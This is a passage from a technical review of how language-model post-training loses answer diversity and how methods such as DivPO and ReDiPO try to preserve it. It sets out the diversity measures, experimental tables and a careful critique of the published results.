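The last row shows the version DQO uses in training, as a weighted term added to the reward. The logarithm of det(L) falls without limit as two responses get closer to identical, which makes training unstable. Chen and colleagues therefore add the identity matrix I, which raises each diagonal entry by 1. For four responses, the score then runs from 1.61 when all are identical to 2.77 when all are at right angles. The two clusters score about halfway between these values, so the training version penalises them much less than the plain determinant does.

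Chen and colleagues weakened this safeguard on a set of general instructions by adding 0.1 to each diagonal entry instead of 1. The share of distinct four-word sequences rose from 0.69 to 0.96, but the average reward fell sharply, from 6.56 to 3.44.

The determinant takes microseconds to compute for small groups, and most of the added time goes to computing embeddings. On a story-writing task, using the determinant lengthened a training step from 21.0 to 22.5 seconds. Like the other embedding measures, the determinant can only reflect differences that the embedding model captures. Replacing that model with either of two others changed the results on general instructions only slightly.

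Chen and colleagues compared the two measures by training models to recommend a city for travel, with a short reason. They then sampled each model 100 times:

| Training | Cities recommended |
|---|---|
| Reward only, with GRPO | Tokyo 97, New York 3 |
| Reward and mean distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 |
| Reward and determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7, and seven others once each |

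Mean distance led to two dominant cities, as expected from the argument about clusters. The determinant produced 11 cities instead of four, but the most common one still made up 45% of the answers. Two randomly chosen recommendations were for different cities 71% of the time with the determinant, 62% with mean distance and 6% with reward alone. Most of the improvement therefore came from rewarding diversity at all. The experiment used a single prompt and reported one model per method, so it illustrates the clustering problem but doesn't show how often it occurs.

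### Same-meaning classifiers and the distinct count

A classifier trained on human judgements can predict whether two responses give essentially the same answer. Li and colleagues score each response by the share of other responses in its group that the classifier labels as different from it. If two of four jokes use the same pun and the other two are distinct, the first two each score 2/3 and the others score 1. Scoring every pair takes 28 comparisons for eight responses and 4,950 for 100.

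The best-known classifier of this kind comes from *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 100 prompts that the researchers wrote and 1,000 from real ChatGPT conversations. The benchmark treats two responses as different only if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore count as one.

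Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs of responses by this standard and trained DeBERTa, a small language model, on 1,000 of them. On the other 100, the classifier agreed with the human labels 79% of the time according to the main text, but 71% according to an appendix.

To compute the distinct count, the benchmark compares each of a model's responses in turn with a random member of every existing group. It adds the response to the first group that matches, or starts a new group if none does. The distinct count is the final number of groups.

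Errors build up in this procedure because each response is compared with several others. If the classifier wrongly matched different responses one time in five, independently, ten completely different answers would receive an average count of only about 5.5. The true error rate must be lower on some prompts, since the small model Llama 3.2 1B averaged 6.74, but the example shows why scores near 10 are hard to reach. The classifier also accepts at most 512 tokens, so it can't compare long stories in full.

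The distinct count ignores quality, so a higher count is an improvement only if quality does not fall. Llama 3.2 1B had the highest count of the 20 models that Zhang and colleagues tested, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest, at 1.76. A second NoveltyBench measure, utility, gives each response a quality score from 1 to 10 but counts it only if it starts a new group. Later responses count for less, because the measure assumes that a user has an 80% chance of asking for another after each one. Llama 3.2 1B scored 2.81 on utility, while Gemma 2 2B, with a distinct count of 5.66, scored 4.63.

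### Language-model judges

A developer can also ask a language model which responses differ most. For DivPO's third criterion, Lanchantin and colleagues had a model pick the most diverse response from the chosen set and the least diverse from the rejected set. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) gives GPT-5.4 a mathematics problem with 32 solutions and averages its 0–10 scores for variety in reasoning, formulas and overall approach. The developer can describe in the prompt whatever kind of difference matters, but each judgement requires a call to a large model. Li and colleagues considered these calls too expensive for training in which the model generates new responses at every step.

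Judges are also more reliable for comparing methods than for choosing individual responses. Chen and colleagues asked people which of two models gave more varied answers to each of 18 prompts, and their judge agreed with those people on most prompts. But when Li and colleagues tested single pairs of responses, GPT-4o and o1-mini matched human labels less often than the small trained classifiers. *One Model, Many Modes* found the same pattern across judges, embeddings and n-grams, which agreed strongly when averaged over many outputs to compare methods, but less on individual outputs. Selection depends on individual outputs, so a measure that ranks methods correctly may still pick the wrong training examples.

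Human ratings of diversity may be influenced by quality. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), three people rated each set of five stories for both. One training method did relatively worse on diversity with these raters than on the automated measure, perhaps because people hesitate to call a set diverse when its stories are poor. Comparing only responses above a quality bar should reduce this effect.

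### Programs that identify a solution

For some tasks, a program can determine which solution a response gives. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces ModeBench, a benchmark built around such programs. Its verifiers return either a failure or the identity of the solution. In graph colouring, for instance, two answers count as different if they are different valid colourings. The check takes little compute and does not depend on wording, but it works only where someone can specify in advance what makes two solutions different.

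Exact identities make it possible to separate variety from accuracy. d'Aliberti and colleagues measure the chance that two correct responses give different solutions:

PCMD = 1 − Σ q_c²

Here q_c is the share of correct responses that give solution c. Pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD) is 0 when every correct response gives the same solution and 0.5 when the correct responses split evenly between two solutions.

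On the three easier levels of ModeBench, leading models answered 99.1% of questions correctly but had an average PCMD of only 0.232. The most varied model with under two billion parameters scored 0.570 but answered only 27.3% of its prompts correctly. Taking more samples did not recover the missing solutions. On Python problems with several hundred valid solutions on average, GPT-5.6 Sol found between one and four in about 500 attempts.

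### Pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Researchers usually estimate it from a larger number of samples, n, of which c are correct:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the chance that a random choice of k samples contains no correct answer. With 2 correct answers in 10 samples, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 into 1 − (1 − p)⁵ instead gives 0.67, and this shortcut underestimates pass@5 on average. Li and colleagues, who credit the estimator to a 2021 paper by Mark Chen and others, drew 256 samples per problem to estimate pass@k up to k = 128.

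Pass@k rewards a model for keeping some chance of success on every problem. A model that solves each of two problems half the time has an average pass@1 of 0.5 and an average pass@10 of 0.999, while a model that always solves one and never solves the other averages 0.5 on both metrics. But pass@k is the same for ten copies of one correct solution as for ten different correct solutions, so *EliteReplay* (2026) also reports U@k, the expected number of different correct strategies among k samples.

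d'Aliberti and colleagues point out that pass@k and counts of distinct correct solutions both rise with accuracy. Suppose one model is correct 25% of the time and divides its correct answers evenly between two solutions. Another is always correct but gives one of the solutions 90% of the time. Over eight samples, the first model has a pass@8 of 0.90 and an expected 1.31 distinct correct solutions, while the second has a pass@8 of 1.00 and an expected 1.57. The second model scores higher on both measures, but its PCMD is 0.18, compared with 0.50 for the first.

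### Why the test needs a different measure

If the same diversity measure is used for training and testing, a model that has learned to exploit the measure's mistakes will appear to have improved. GX-Chen and colleagues avoided this problem when measuring quality by scoring their trained models with a second reward model.

Li and colleagues trained a new classifier for DARLING, their reinforcement-learning method, and evaluated the results with NoveltyBench's original classifier. Both classifiers learned from the same human annotations, so the evaluation may not be an independent test. If those annotations led both to misclassify some superficial difference as a new idea, training would encourage that difference and raise the benchmark score.

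Li and colleagues' n-gram experiment shows how much the choice of test can matter. They rewarded Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for quality and for four-word runs that no other response in the group contained. After training, its score for different four-word runs on NoveltyBench rose from 93.9% to 95.6%, but its distinct count fell from 5.28 to 3.59.

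## Diverse Preference Optimization: pairing the rarest good response with the commonest poor one

DivPO uses a relative quality bar and a diversity criterion to choose preference pairs, then trains on those pairs with the ordinary DPO loss. For each training prompt, Lanchantin and colleagues:

1. sample N responses from the model
2. score each response with a reward model or a rule
3. use ρ to form a chosen set from the top of the score range and a rejected set from the bottom
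4. pick the most diverse response in the chosen set and the least diverse one in the rejected set
5. add the two to the training data as a preference pair.

The loss for a pair is:

L = −log σ(β log[π(y_c) / π_ref(y_c)] − β log[π(y_r) / π_ref(y_r)])

In this loss, y_c is the chosen response, y_r is the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Lanchantin and colleagues set β to 0.1 in all their DivPO experiments. At the start of training, the model and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.626.

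The loss depends only on how much each response's probability has changed since the start of training, so diversity affects training only through the choice of pairs. The loss also keeps favoring a rare response after it has become common. For σ to reach 0.9 at β = 0.1, the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's would have to grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion. In practice, the number of training steps determines how far the probabilities move.

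In offline training, the developer builds all the pairs from the starting model and then trains on them. In online training, the developer repeats the five steps for each batch of prompts, using the current model. Online training takes more compute, but it can adjust to changes in the model. If a once-rare response becomes common, it will appear often in later pools and the criterion will select something else, whereas offline pairs keep promoting whatever was rare at the start. Ordinary online DPO has no such correction, and Lanchantin and colleagues note that it is especially prone to collapse because the training data becomes less varied as the model's responses do.

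### What one pair does to the probabilities

The pool of eight responses from the discussion of quality bars shows how DivPO's pairs differ from ordinary DPO's. Suppose the four responses in the chosen set have probabilities 0.30, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.02 under the model, and the three in the rejected set have 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01. Ordinary DPO does not use these probabilities. It pairs the response with the highest score (0.20) with the one with the lowest score (0.10). DivPO with the log-probability criterion pairs the least probable chosen response (probability 0.02, score 0.17) with the most probable rejected one (probability 0.15, score 0.12).

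The table shows one update in an idealised model where each response is a separate option. The update doubles the weight of the chosen response, halves that of the rejected one, and rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1.

| Score | Set | Before | After DPO | After DivPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Chosen | 0.300 | 0.463 | 0.317 |
| 0.19 | Chosen | 0.200 | 0.154 | 0.212 |
| 0.18 | Chosen | 0.050 | 0.039 | 0.053 |
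| 0.17 | Chosen | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.042 |
| 0.12 | Rejected | 0.150 | 0.116 | 0.079 |
| 0.11 | Rejected | 0.040 | 0.031 | 0.042 |
| 0.10 | Rejected | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.011 |
| All others | – | 0.230 | 0.178 | 0.243 |

DPO raises the probability of a response that was already the most common and lowers the probability of one that the model hardly ever gave. The other good responses lose probability. DivPO doubles the probability of the rare good response and lowers the probability of a poor response that the model gave often.

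But DivPO slightly raises the probability of the dominant good response, from 0.300 to 0.317, because that response receives part of the probability that the rejected one loses. Its share of the total probability on good responses falls only from 53% to 51%, while DPO raises it to 69%. A single DivPO update therefore avoids most of the harm that DPO does to variety but does little to even out the good responses. A real model also uses the same weights for all responses, so promoting one rare response may promote others like it.

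### Random characters

The task of inventing a character is different because both sets contain all the valid responses. The quality bar tests only the format, so an absurd name or a nonexistent city would pass. But using the same responses in both sets makes the rejected response the most common *valid* one. In the idealised update above, pairing the responses with probabilities 0.02 and 0.30 would cut the dominant answer's probability from 0.30 to 0.17.

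Before training, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct named more than 10% of its characters Astrid. To measure diversity, Lanchantin and colleagues generated 10,000 characters from each trained model and divided the number of different values for each attribute by the number of valid outputs. Across first names, cities and occupations, this ratio averaged 54.14% for online DivPO with the word-frequency criterion and 8.54% for online DPO.

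The paper's abstract describes this result as 45.6% more diverse attributes. That figure is the difference in percentage points, and the relative gain is more than sixfold. The comparison with the model before training is more informative. DivPO's ratio was 30.07 percentage points higher than the starting model's, which was therefore about 24%.

The ratio also depends on how many outputs are valid, because values repeat more as a sample grows. Only 45.5% of the starting model's outputs were valid, so its 24% represents about 1,100 different values per attribute among 4,550 valid characters. DPO's 8.54% represents at most 854 values, the number if all 10,000 outputs were valid. DPO did lose variety, but training on pairs of valid and invalid outputs should have made many more of its outputs valid. If so, the fall from 24% to 8.54% exaggerates the loss. For the same reason, the 30-point difference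 between DivPO and the starting model may understate DivPO's gain in variety.

DivPO produced more one-off names and also spread probability more evenly over the most frequent names. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose less likely words more often, increased variety too, but the reward model ArmoRM then scored the characters much lower, a drop that DivPO avoided. Online DivPO beat the offline version by up to 9.14 points. The log-probability and word-frequency criteria did about equally well.

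This experiment shows a larger gain over the starting model than any other DivPO experiment. But it uses only one prompt, and its short, separate attributes make real differences easy to count.

### Keywords for a story, and the stories

In a task with no format check, Lanchantin and colleagues asked for five words that could be used in a story with a given title. They generated 6,000 titles with Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, using 5,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. For each training title, they sampled 100 responses from the 8B model and scored them with ArmoRM. They trained offline for 1,000 steps.

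The table gives results for the log-probability criterion. Each test title had 16 responses of five words, so at most 80 different words were possible. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which ArmoRM scored the trained model's response higher than the starting model's.

| Training | Different words | Mean ArmoRM score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8 | 0.1178 | – |
| DPO | 31.1 | 0.1759 | 84% |
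| DivPO, ρ = 0.01 | 26.2 | 0.1752 | 88% |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.1 | 34.3 | 0.1716 | 84% |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.2 | 44.4 | 0.1645 | 76% |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.3 | 54.3 | 0.1645 | 68% |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.4 | 64.6 | 0.1579 | 54% |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.5 | 72.1 | 0.1446 | 40% |

The abstract also reports a 74.6% increase in story diversity. Unlike the figure for characters, this is a relative increase, from 31.1 different words with DPO to 54.3 at ρ = 0.3. The increase over the starting model is 13.6%.

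Lanchantin and colleagues estimate that this variety lowers quality by 6.4%, based on the drop in the mean ArmoRM score. That percentage may understate the loss, because ArmoRM's scores lie in a narrow range. The win rate fell from 84% to 68% over the same step.

The mean score also doesn't reliably show improvement over the starting model. At ρ = 0.5, the trained model has a higher mean than the starting model but loses 60% of the comparisons. A minority of very low scores must be pulling down the starting model's mean, probably the zeros that the researchers gave to responses that broke the five-word rule. Much of the reported 39.6% gain in quality at ρ = 0.3 may therefore come from learning to stop after five words.

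At ρ = 0.5, the chosen response in every training pair scored at least as high as the rejected one, and usually higher. Yet the trained model loses most comparisons with the model it started from. The two responses in a pair can have similar scores at this setting but very different probabilities, so the model seems to have learned more about rarity than about quality.

At the other extreme, ρ = 0.01 should select almost the same pairs as ordinary DPO, but it produced five fewer distinct words. This gap may be ordinary variation between training runs. If so, differences of a few words elsewhere in the table mean little, though the steady rise from ρ = 0.1 to 0.5 is far too large to dismiss as noise.

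The other diversity criteria gave worse trade-offs between variety and win rate than log-probability, which also took the least compute. At ρ = 0.3, word frequency gave 43.7 different words and a language-model judge gave 42.3, so both kept more variety than DPO but less than the starting model. At ρ = 0.5, they reached 55.3 and 56.9, about the same as log-probability at ρ = 0.3, but with win rates of 55% and 48% instead of 68%.

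The full-story experiment used these keywords as prompts. For each title, every trained model supplied 16 sets of keywords, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, without further training, wrote a one-paragraph story from each set. The experiment therefore tests whether varied keywords lead another model to write varied stories.

The more varied keywords did lead to more varied stories, but most of the gain was lost. With keywords from DivPO at ρ = 0.3, the 16 stories contained 814 different words on average, compared with 708 for DPO's keywords and 766 for the starting model's. DivPO's advantage over DPO fell from 75% in the keywords to 15% in the stories, and its advantage over the starting model fell to 6%. A model writing stories will use many of the same words whatever keywords it receives. The ArmoRM scores were close, at 0.1600 for DivPO, 0.1638 for DPO and 0.1609 for the starting model.

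### Ordinary instructions

In the broadest experiment, Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They sampled 32 responses per prompt, scored them with ArmoRM, and trained for 500 steps with the log-probability criterion. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions in which GPT-4 compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers. The word counts below cover 32 answers per instruction, and lengths are in characters.

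| Training | Different words | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,393 | 23.6% | 25.2% | 2,643 |
| DPO | 995 | 41.3% | 38.8% | 1,915 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.1 | 1,181 | 42.7% | 42.0% | 1,978 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.2 | 1,178 | 44.1% | 39.7% | 1,835 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.3 | 1,327 | 41.7% | 41.4% | 1,985 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.4 | 1,455 | 42.3% | 42.5% | 2,138 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.5 | 1,910 | 31.3% | 32.8% | 3,878 |

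At ρ = 0.4, DivPO used 46% more distinct words than DPO and slightly more than the starting model. Its answers were shorter than the starting model's, so length did not inflate that count.

The gain in quality over DPO is much less certain. At ρ = 0.4, the length-controlled win rate rose from 41.30% to 42.29%. This is a relative gain of 2.4%, but only about one percentage point, which is less than the standard error of about 1.4 points reported for each model's win rate. Lanchantin and colleagues argue that training on a wider variety of good responses can itself raise quality. All four settings from 0.1 to 0.4 beat DPO, which gives the idea some support. But when the researchers trained with the same pool size and scored answers to 470 other prompts with ArmoRM, ρ = 0.4 scored slightly below DPO, at 0.1776 against 0.1792. A safer reading is that DivPO kept nearly all of DPO's improvement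 in quality.

### Why answers doubled in length at ρ = 0.5

Raising ρ from 0.4 to 0.5 nearly doubled the mean length of the answers and cut the length-controlled win rate by 11 points. The log-probability criterion is a likely cause, because it favours long responses unless the developer corrects for length. Lanchantin and colleagues describe no such correction for ordinary instructions.

If this were the whole explanation, length should rise steadily with ρ, because larger sets give the criterion more responses to choose between. On AlpacaEval, length barely moved until the last step. On the 470 other prompts it rose only slightly even then:

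| Training, 32 samples per prompt | Words per answer | Negative log-probability per answer | The same, per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 284 | 146 | 0.51 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.1 | 292 | 238 | 0.81 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.3 | 289 | 283 | 0.98 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.5 | 304 | 538 | 1.77 |

At ρ = 0.5, answers to these prompts were only 7% longer than DPO's, but each word was more than three times as unpredictable. Training mainly taught the model to write less likely text, which is what the criterion selected for.

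A few very long answers could have caused the doubling in average length on AlpacaEval. If one answer in ten ran to 20,000 characters while the rest stayed near 2,100, the mean would be about 3,900. A model that has learned to prefer unlikely words may also be more likely to miss a natural place to stop. This can't be confirmed from the published averages, and a different limit on answer length in the two evaluations could also have contributed.

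Results from other researchers' versions of DivPO also count against a simple length explanation. Samuel and colleagues normalised the log-probability for length, yet their DivPO-trained Llama wrote 182 words per answer on NoveltyBench, up from 131 before training. Ordinary DPO, which has no diversity criterion, raised the figure to 150. Deshpande and colleagues used entropy as the criterion and found that stories became shorter. The criterion can therefore make responses longer or shorter, but other factors also affect their length.

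The loss of quality at ρ = 0.5 has a more direct explanation. The bar sits halfway between the best and worst scores in the pool, and the criterion then looks for the least likely response above it. A larger pool should make this worse. It is more likely to contain a very strange response, and its worst score is likely to be lower, which lowers the bar. Lanchantin and colleagues varied the pool size, and the mean ArmoRM scores follow this pattern:

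| Samples per prompt | DPO | DivPO, ρ = 0.2 | DivPO, ρ = 0.4 | DivPO, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.1803 | 0.1804 | 0.1764 | 0.1699 |
| 32 | 0.1792 | 0.1794 | 0.1776 | 0.1620 |
| 64 | 0.1791 | 0.1790 | 0.1442 | 0.1244 |

Quadrupling the pool does serious damage when the bar is loose, although answers at ρ = 0.5 grew by only 14 words. The size of the pool hardly matters if the bar is strict. A developer who samples more responses to find rarer good answers therefore also has to tighten the bar, because a value of ρ that works well for 32 samples can fail at 64.

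### Tests by other researchers

Lanchantin and colleagues mostly measured variety by counting words, so their results leave open whether DivPO gives more different *answers*. Two later comparisons used NoveltyBench's distinct count to find out:

| Model and comparison | Before training | Reward-only training | DivPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, against GRPO | 5.28 | 2.08 | 4.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, against DPO | 5.16 | 3.67 | 4.97 |
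| Olmo 3 7B, against DPO | 5.57 | 5.17 | 5.23 |
| Qwen3 4B, against DPO | 2.56 | 2.56 | 2.57 |

The GRPO comparison comes from Li and colleagues, who tested DivPO against DARLING. Three of DivPO's developers took part, so a careless implementation is unlikely. Li and colleagues used 10,000 WildChat prompts, as in the original experiment, but a different reward model, Athene. They do not report their ρ or their diversity criterion.

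DivPO reduced the number of distinct answers by 0.94, compared with 3.20 for GRPO, but it also improved quality less. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 31.9% to 43.5% with DivPO and to 48.7% with GRPO. On Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, the win rate rose from 7.1% to 54.4% with DivPO and to 61.1% with GRPO.

We can't tell from this comparison how much of the preserved variety came from DivPO's choice of pairs. GRPO trains on fresh responses at every step, while DivPO learns from preference pairs, so the two methods may move the model different distances from its starting point, and a model that moves less usually loses less variety. An ordinary DPO run with the same reward model would have separated the effect of pair choice from the effect of training method, but Li and colleagues did not include one.

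The DivPO results show that varied wording doesn't guarantee varied answers. After DivPO, the share of different four-word sequences was 94.1%, compared with 93.9% before, but the number of distinct answers had fallen by nearly a fifth.

Samuel and colleagues compared DivPO with both ReDiPO and ordinary DPO. They trained three models on 5,535 open-ended prompts from Dolly, a set of human-written instructions, and gave each method the same number of training steps. Their Llama result is the clearest evidence that DivPO's choice of pairs preserves variety. DPO cut the distinct count from 5.16 to 3.67, while DivPO left it at 4.97, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two trained models do not overlap.

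In one example, the Llama model was asked ten times to name a style of combat sport. It answered boxing eight times before training and all ten times after DPO. After DivPO, it answered boxing eight times, and the other answers were judo and Brazilian jiu-jitsu.

DPO hardly changed the number of distinct answers on Olmo and Qwen, so there was little loss of variety for DivPO to prevent. If DivPO could restore variety that earlier training had removed, Qwen's count should have risen noticeably, since it began at only 2.56 distinct answers in ten, but it rose by just 0.01.

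Differences in implementation could explain part of this. Samuel and colleagues normalised log-probability for length, ranked the resulting pairs by it and kept the top ones. They also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. But LoRA did not prevent a large gain, since their own method raised the count substantially on all three models with the same LoRA set-up.

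DivPO also made Llama worse at following instructions. IFEval measures how often a model satisfies every checkable instruction in a prompt, such as a word limit or a required format. Llama's score fell from 74.3% to 60.4% with DivPO and to 64.5% with DPO. Its answers there grew from 264 words to 411 with DivPO, which may have put some of them over a word limit. Olmo and Qwen scored slightly higher after DivPO than before training.

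The short-story test by Deshpande and colleagues is further from the original method because it used entropy as the criterion and took the chosen and rejected sets from the top and bottom quarters of the quality scores. DivPO did not significantly change the range of meaning within each story for either Llama 3.1 8B or Olmo 2 7B, but the test used only 70 stories per model and did not measure differences between stories. The team also trained Olmo 2 13B on pairs from the 7B model. Its 100 generated characters had 41 different first names, 35 cities and 19 occupations, the same numbers as before training.

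### Limiting a loss or restoring variety

On open-ended prompts, the evidence suggests that DivPO improves quality while losing less variety than training on reward alone. In the two NoveltyBench comparisons, however, it did not increase the number of distinct answers over the starting model, apart from a negligible rise on Qwen. DivPO clearly exceeded the starting model's variety only in experiments that counted names, cities, occupations or individual words, where rare wording usually means a different answer.

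Another advantage of the character task was that DivPO could reject the most common good answer, because the chosen and rejected sets both contained every valid response. With a reward-model bar, the rejected response must come from the bottom of the score range, so an overused good answer near the top is usually not rejected. Letting DivPO reject such answers in open-ended tasks might produce larger gains, but it would also weaken the pressure towards higher quality.

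The three models that Samuel and colleagues tested still had plenty of variety to recover. Their base versions gave between 8.17 and 8.79 distinct answers in ten, although many were poor. But DivPO, as Lanchantin and colleagues designed it, samples its pool from the instruct model, so it can select only answers that the instruct model still gives.

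## Pairs of equal quality, and good answers the trained model no longer produces

Taking more samples does little to recover an answer that an instruct model has almost stopped giving. Suppose the base model gives an answer 5% of the time and the instruct model gives it 0.05% of the time. Sixteen samples from the base model have a 56% chance of including it, compared with 0.8% for sixteen from the instruct model. The instruct model would need about 1,640 samples per prompt to reach 56%, so a developer who wants such answers has to get them from another source.

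The pairs that Lanchantin and colleagues build for DivPO also mix quality with novelty, because the two responses differ in both. Training can lower the loss by favouring good answers, unusual answers or both. If the chosen response is a careful answer about judo and the rejected one is a careless answer about boxing, the model may learn to write carefully and still name boxing every time.

ReDiPO, which Samuel and colleagues published in May 2026, addresses both problems. It adds the base model's answers to the pool, and it pairs responses with similar reward scores so that novelty is the main difference between them.

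### How ReDiPO builds its pairs

For each prompt, Samuel and colleagues:

1. sample 16 responses from the instruct model and 16 from its base model
2. have the instruct model rewrite each base response in its own style, keeping the subject, answer, stance, tone and facts
3. remove any response that another language model marks as unsafe
4. remove responses below the quality bar, and drop prompts with too few survivors
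5. list every pair of survivors whose reward scores differ by at most ε, which they set to 6
6. choose the response in each pair that is further from its nearest neighbour in the pool, and reject the other
7. rank the pairs by the difference between those two distances and keep the top 25%, using no response in more than 16 pairs.

The instruct model then trains on these pairs with ordinary DPO.

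Raw base responses are rewritten because they may ignore the instruction or not read like an assistant's answers, but rewriting can also change the answer itself. One of the researchers checked 30 rewritten responses per model and found that the original topic was fully or partly preserved in 28 for Olmo, 26 for Llama and 21 for Qwen. Qwen's failures came largely from empty or incoherent base responses, which left nothing to preserve. The code that vsamuel2003 published as *ReDiPO* also drops base responses when the instruct model's response is clearly better.

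The safety check removed only 1% to 2% of responses. The quality bar then removed 48% of Qwen's remaining responses, 55% of Olmo's and 59% of Llama's. Llama ended up with pairs for only 1,925 of the 5,535 prompts, so it trained on about a third of them.

### What the models gained and lost

The table compares each instruct model before and after ReDiPO. MT-Bench is a judge model's score from 1 to 10 on 80 multi-turn questions. HarmBench is the share of harmful requests the model fulfils, so lower is better. Arena-Hard compares the model's answers with GPT-4o's on 500 difficult prompts.

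| Model | Distinct count | MT-Bench | IFEval | HarmBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, before | 2.56 | 7.45 | 81.7% | 4.2% | 28.8% |
| with ReDiPO | 6.00 | 7.04 | 81.2% | 2.9% | 28.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B, before | 5.57 | 6.92 | 82.3% | 10.4% | 14.0% |
| with ReDiPO | 7.43 | 6.96 | 84.3% | 8.3% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 5.16 | 6.48 | 74.3% | 22.5% | 19.3% |
| with ReDiPO | 7.42 | 6.59 | 68.4% | 19.2% | 18.6% |

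ReDiPO closed between 55% and 72% of the gap in distinct count between each instruct model and its base model, whereas DivPO left the counts roughly unchanged or slightly lower. Using the system prompt to ask the instruct models for unusual answers helped much less, giving averages of 3.75 for Qwen, 6.34 for Olmo and 5.21 for Llama. Longer answers can't explain Llama's gain, because its answers on NoveltyBench averaged 131 words before training and 132 after.

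When asked ten times for a combat sport, Llama now answered boxing four times, wrestling and karate twice each, and judo and Brazilian jiu-jitsu once each. Qwen's answers to a prompt to invent a game monster changed less completely. Before training, it kept describing the translucent spirit of a lost child. After ReDiPO, its ten answers described ten different kinds of monster by Samuel and colleagues' count, including a spider and a stone, but seven of the ten names still contained "Glimmer" or "Gloom". This is probably because the instruct model had rewritten the base model's answers in its own style.

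The clearest loss is on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions. With ReDiPO, Llama's score fell by 5.9 points. Ordinary DPO and DivPO lowered it by more, so the cause is probably something the three training runs share, not how ReDiPO chooses pairs. Most other changes in quality and safety are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. On Llama, ReDiPO turned 7 safe responses to HarmBench requests unsafe and 15 unsafe responses safe, while DPO turned 40 safe responses unsafe.

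However, the scores on IFEval, HarmBench and Arena-Hard describe the model's default answer and give little evidence about the rarer answers that ReDiPO promotes. For these benchmarks, Samuel and colleagues generated one answer per prompt, always taking the most probable next token, but they measured diversity by sampling ten answers at a temperature of 1. NoveltyBench's utility score would have covered the quality of the varied answers, but they report only the distinct count.

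A distinct count may also miss some kinds of sameness. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that the emotional arcs and openings of stories still became more uniform under training methods designed to preserve diversity.

### Which part does the work

Samuel and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time on Olmo.

| Version | Distinct count | MT-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
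| Before training | 5.57 | 6.92 | 10.4% |
| Random pairs | 5.76 | 6.96 | 10.4% |
| No rewriting | 6.64 | 6.81 | 10.0% |
| No ε limit | 7.18 | 6.89 | 9.6% |
| No quality filter | 7.21 | 6.71 | 9.2% |
| Full method | 7.43 | 6.96 | 8.3% |

(The paper's tables disagree about the full method's MT-Bench score, giving 6.96 twice and 7.05 once.)

Choosing pairs at random removed about 90% of the gain in variety, so the pairs have to favour the more distinct response consistently. Putting the base model's answers into the training data isn't enough by itself. Leaving out the rewriting removed about 40% of the gain. Removing either the ε limit or the quality filter lowered the distinct count by only about 0.2, well within the uncertainty of about 0.5 on the full method's result. Both changes also slightly lowered the quality and safety scores.

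Samuel and colleagues did not apply the same pairing rule to the instruct model's responses alone, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from recovering lost answers and how much from pairing responses of similar quality. Qwen's results are indirect evidence that the base model's answers mattered. Its instruct model gave the least varied answers of the three, so its own responses probably contained few alternatives, yet it made the largest gain.

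Models other than the base model can also be outside sources of variety. Deshpande and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 could supply useful training pairs for the 13-billion-parameter version. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* instead widens the range of what the model itself can write by training the base model further on varied creative writing before reinforcement learning.

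### Does a gap of 6 count as equal quality?

ReDiPO's reward model gives unbounded scores, so its limit of ε = 6 on the score gap within a pair has no fixed meaning. Under the standard formula for converting a score gap into a probability, people have a 95% chance of preferring the higher-scoring response at a gap of 3 and a 99.8% chance at a gap of 6, so the limit allows pairs of very unequal quality. For example, ReDiPO can pair a boxing answer that scores 15 with a judo answer that scores 10 and train the model to prefer judo, even though the formula implies a 99.3% chance that people prefer the boxing answer.

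*Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) scored 400 responses to each of two prompts with an earlier reward model from the same Skywork series, and the standard deviations were 3.7 and 5.4. If scores are normally distributed, limiting the score difference within a pair to ε = 6 would admit about 75% of random pairs for the first prompt and 57% for the second. ReDiPO's quality filter removes low scores before pairing, which should raise those shares. The newer reward model may use a different scale, but if its spread is similar, the limit excludes only the most unequal pairs. That would explain why removing it made so little difference.

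Samuel and colleagues also tried tighter limits on Olmo, keeping either the top quarter or the top half of the ranked pairs.

| Limit | Distinct count, top quarter | MT-Bench | Distinct count, top half | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 6.93 | 7.13 | 7.17 | 7.08 |
| ε = 3 | 7.09 | 6.98 | 7.18 | 7.04 |
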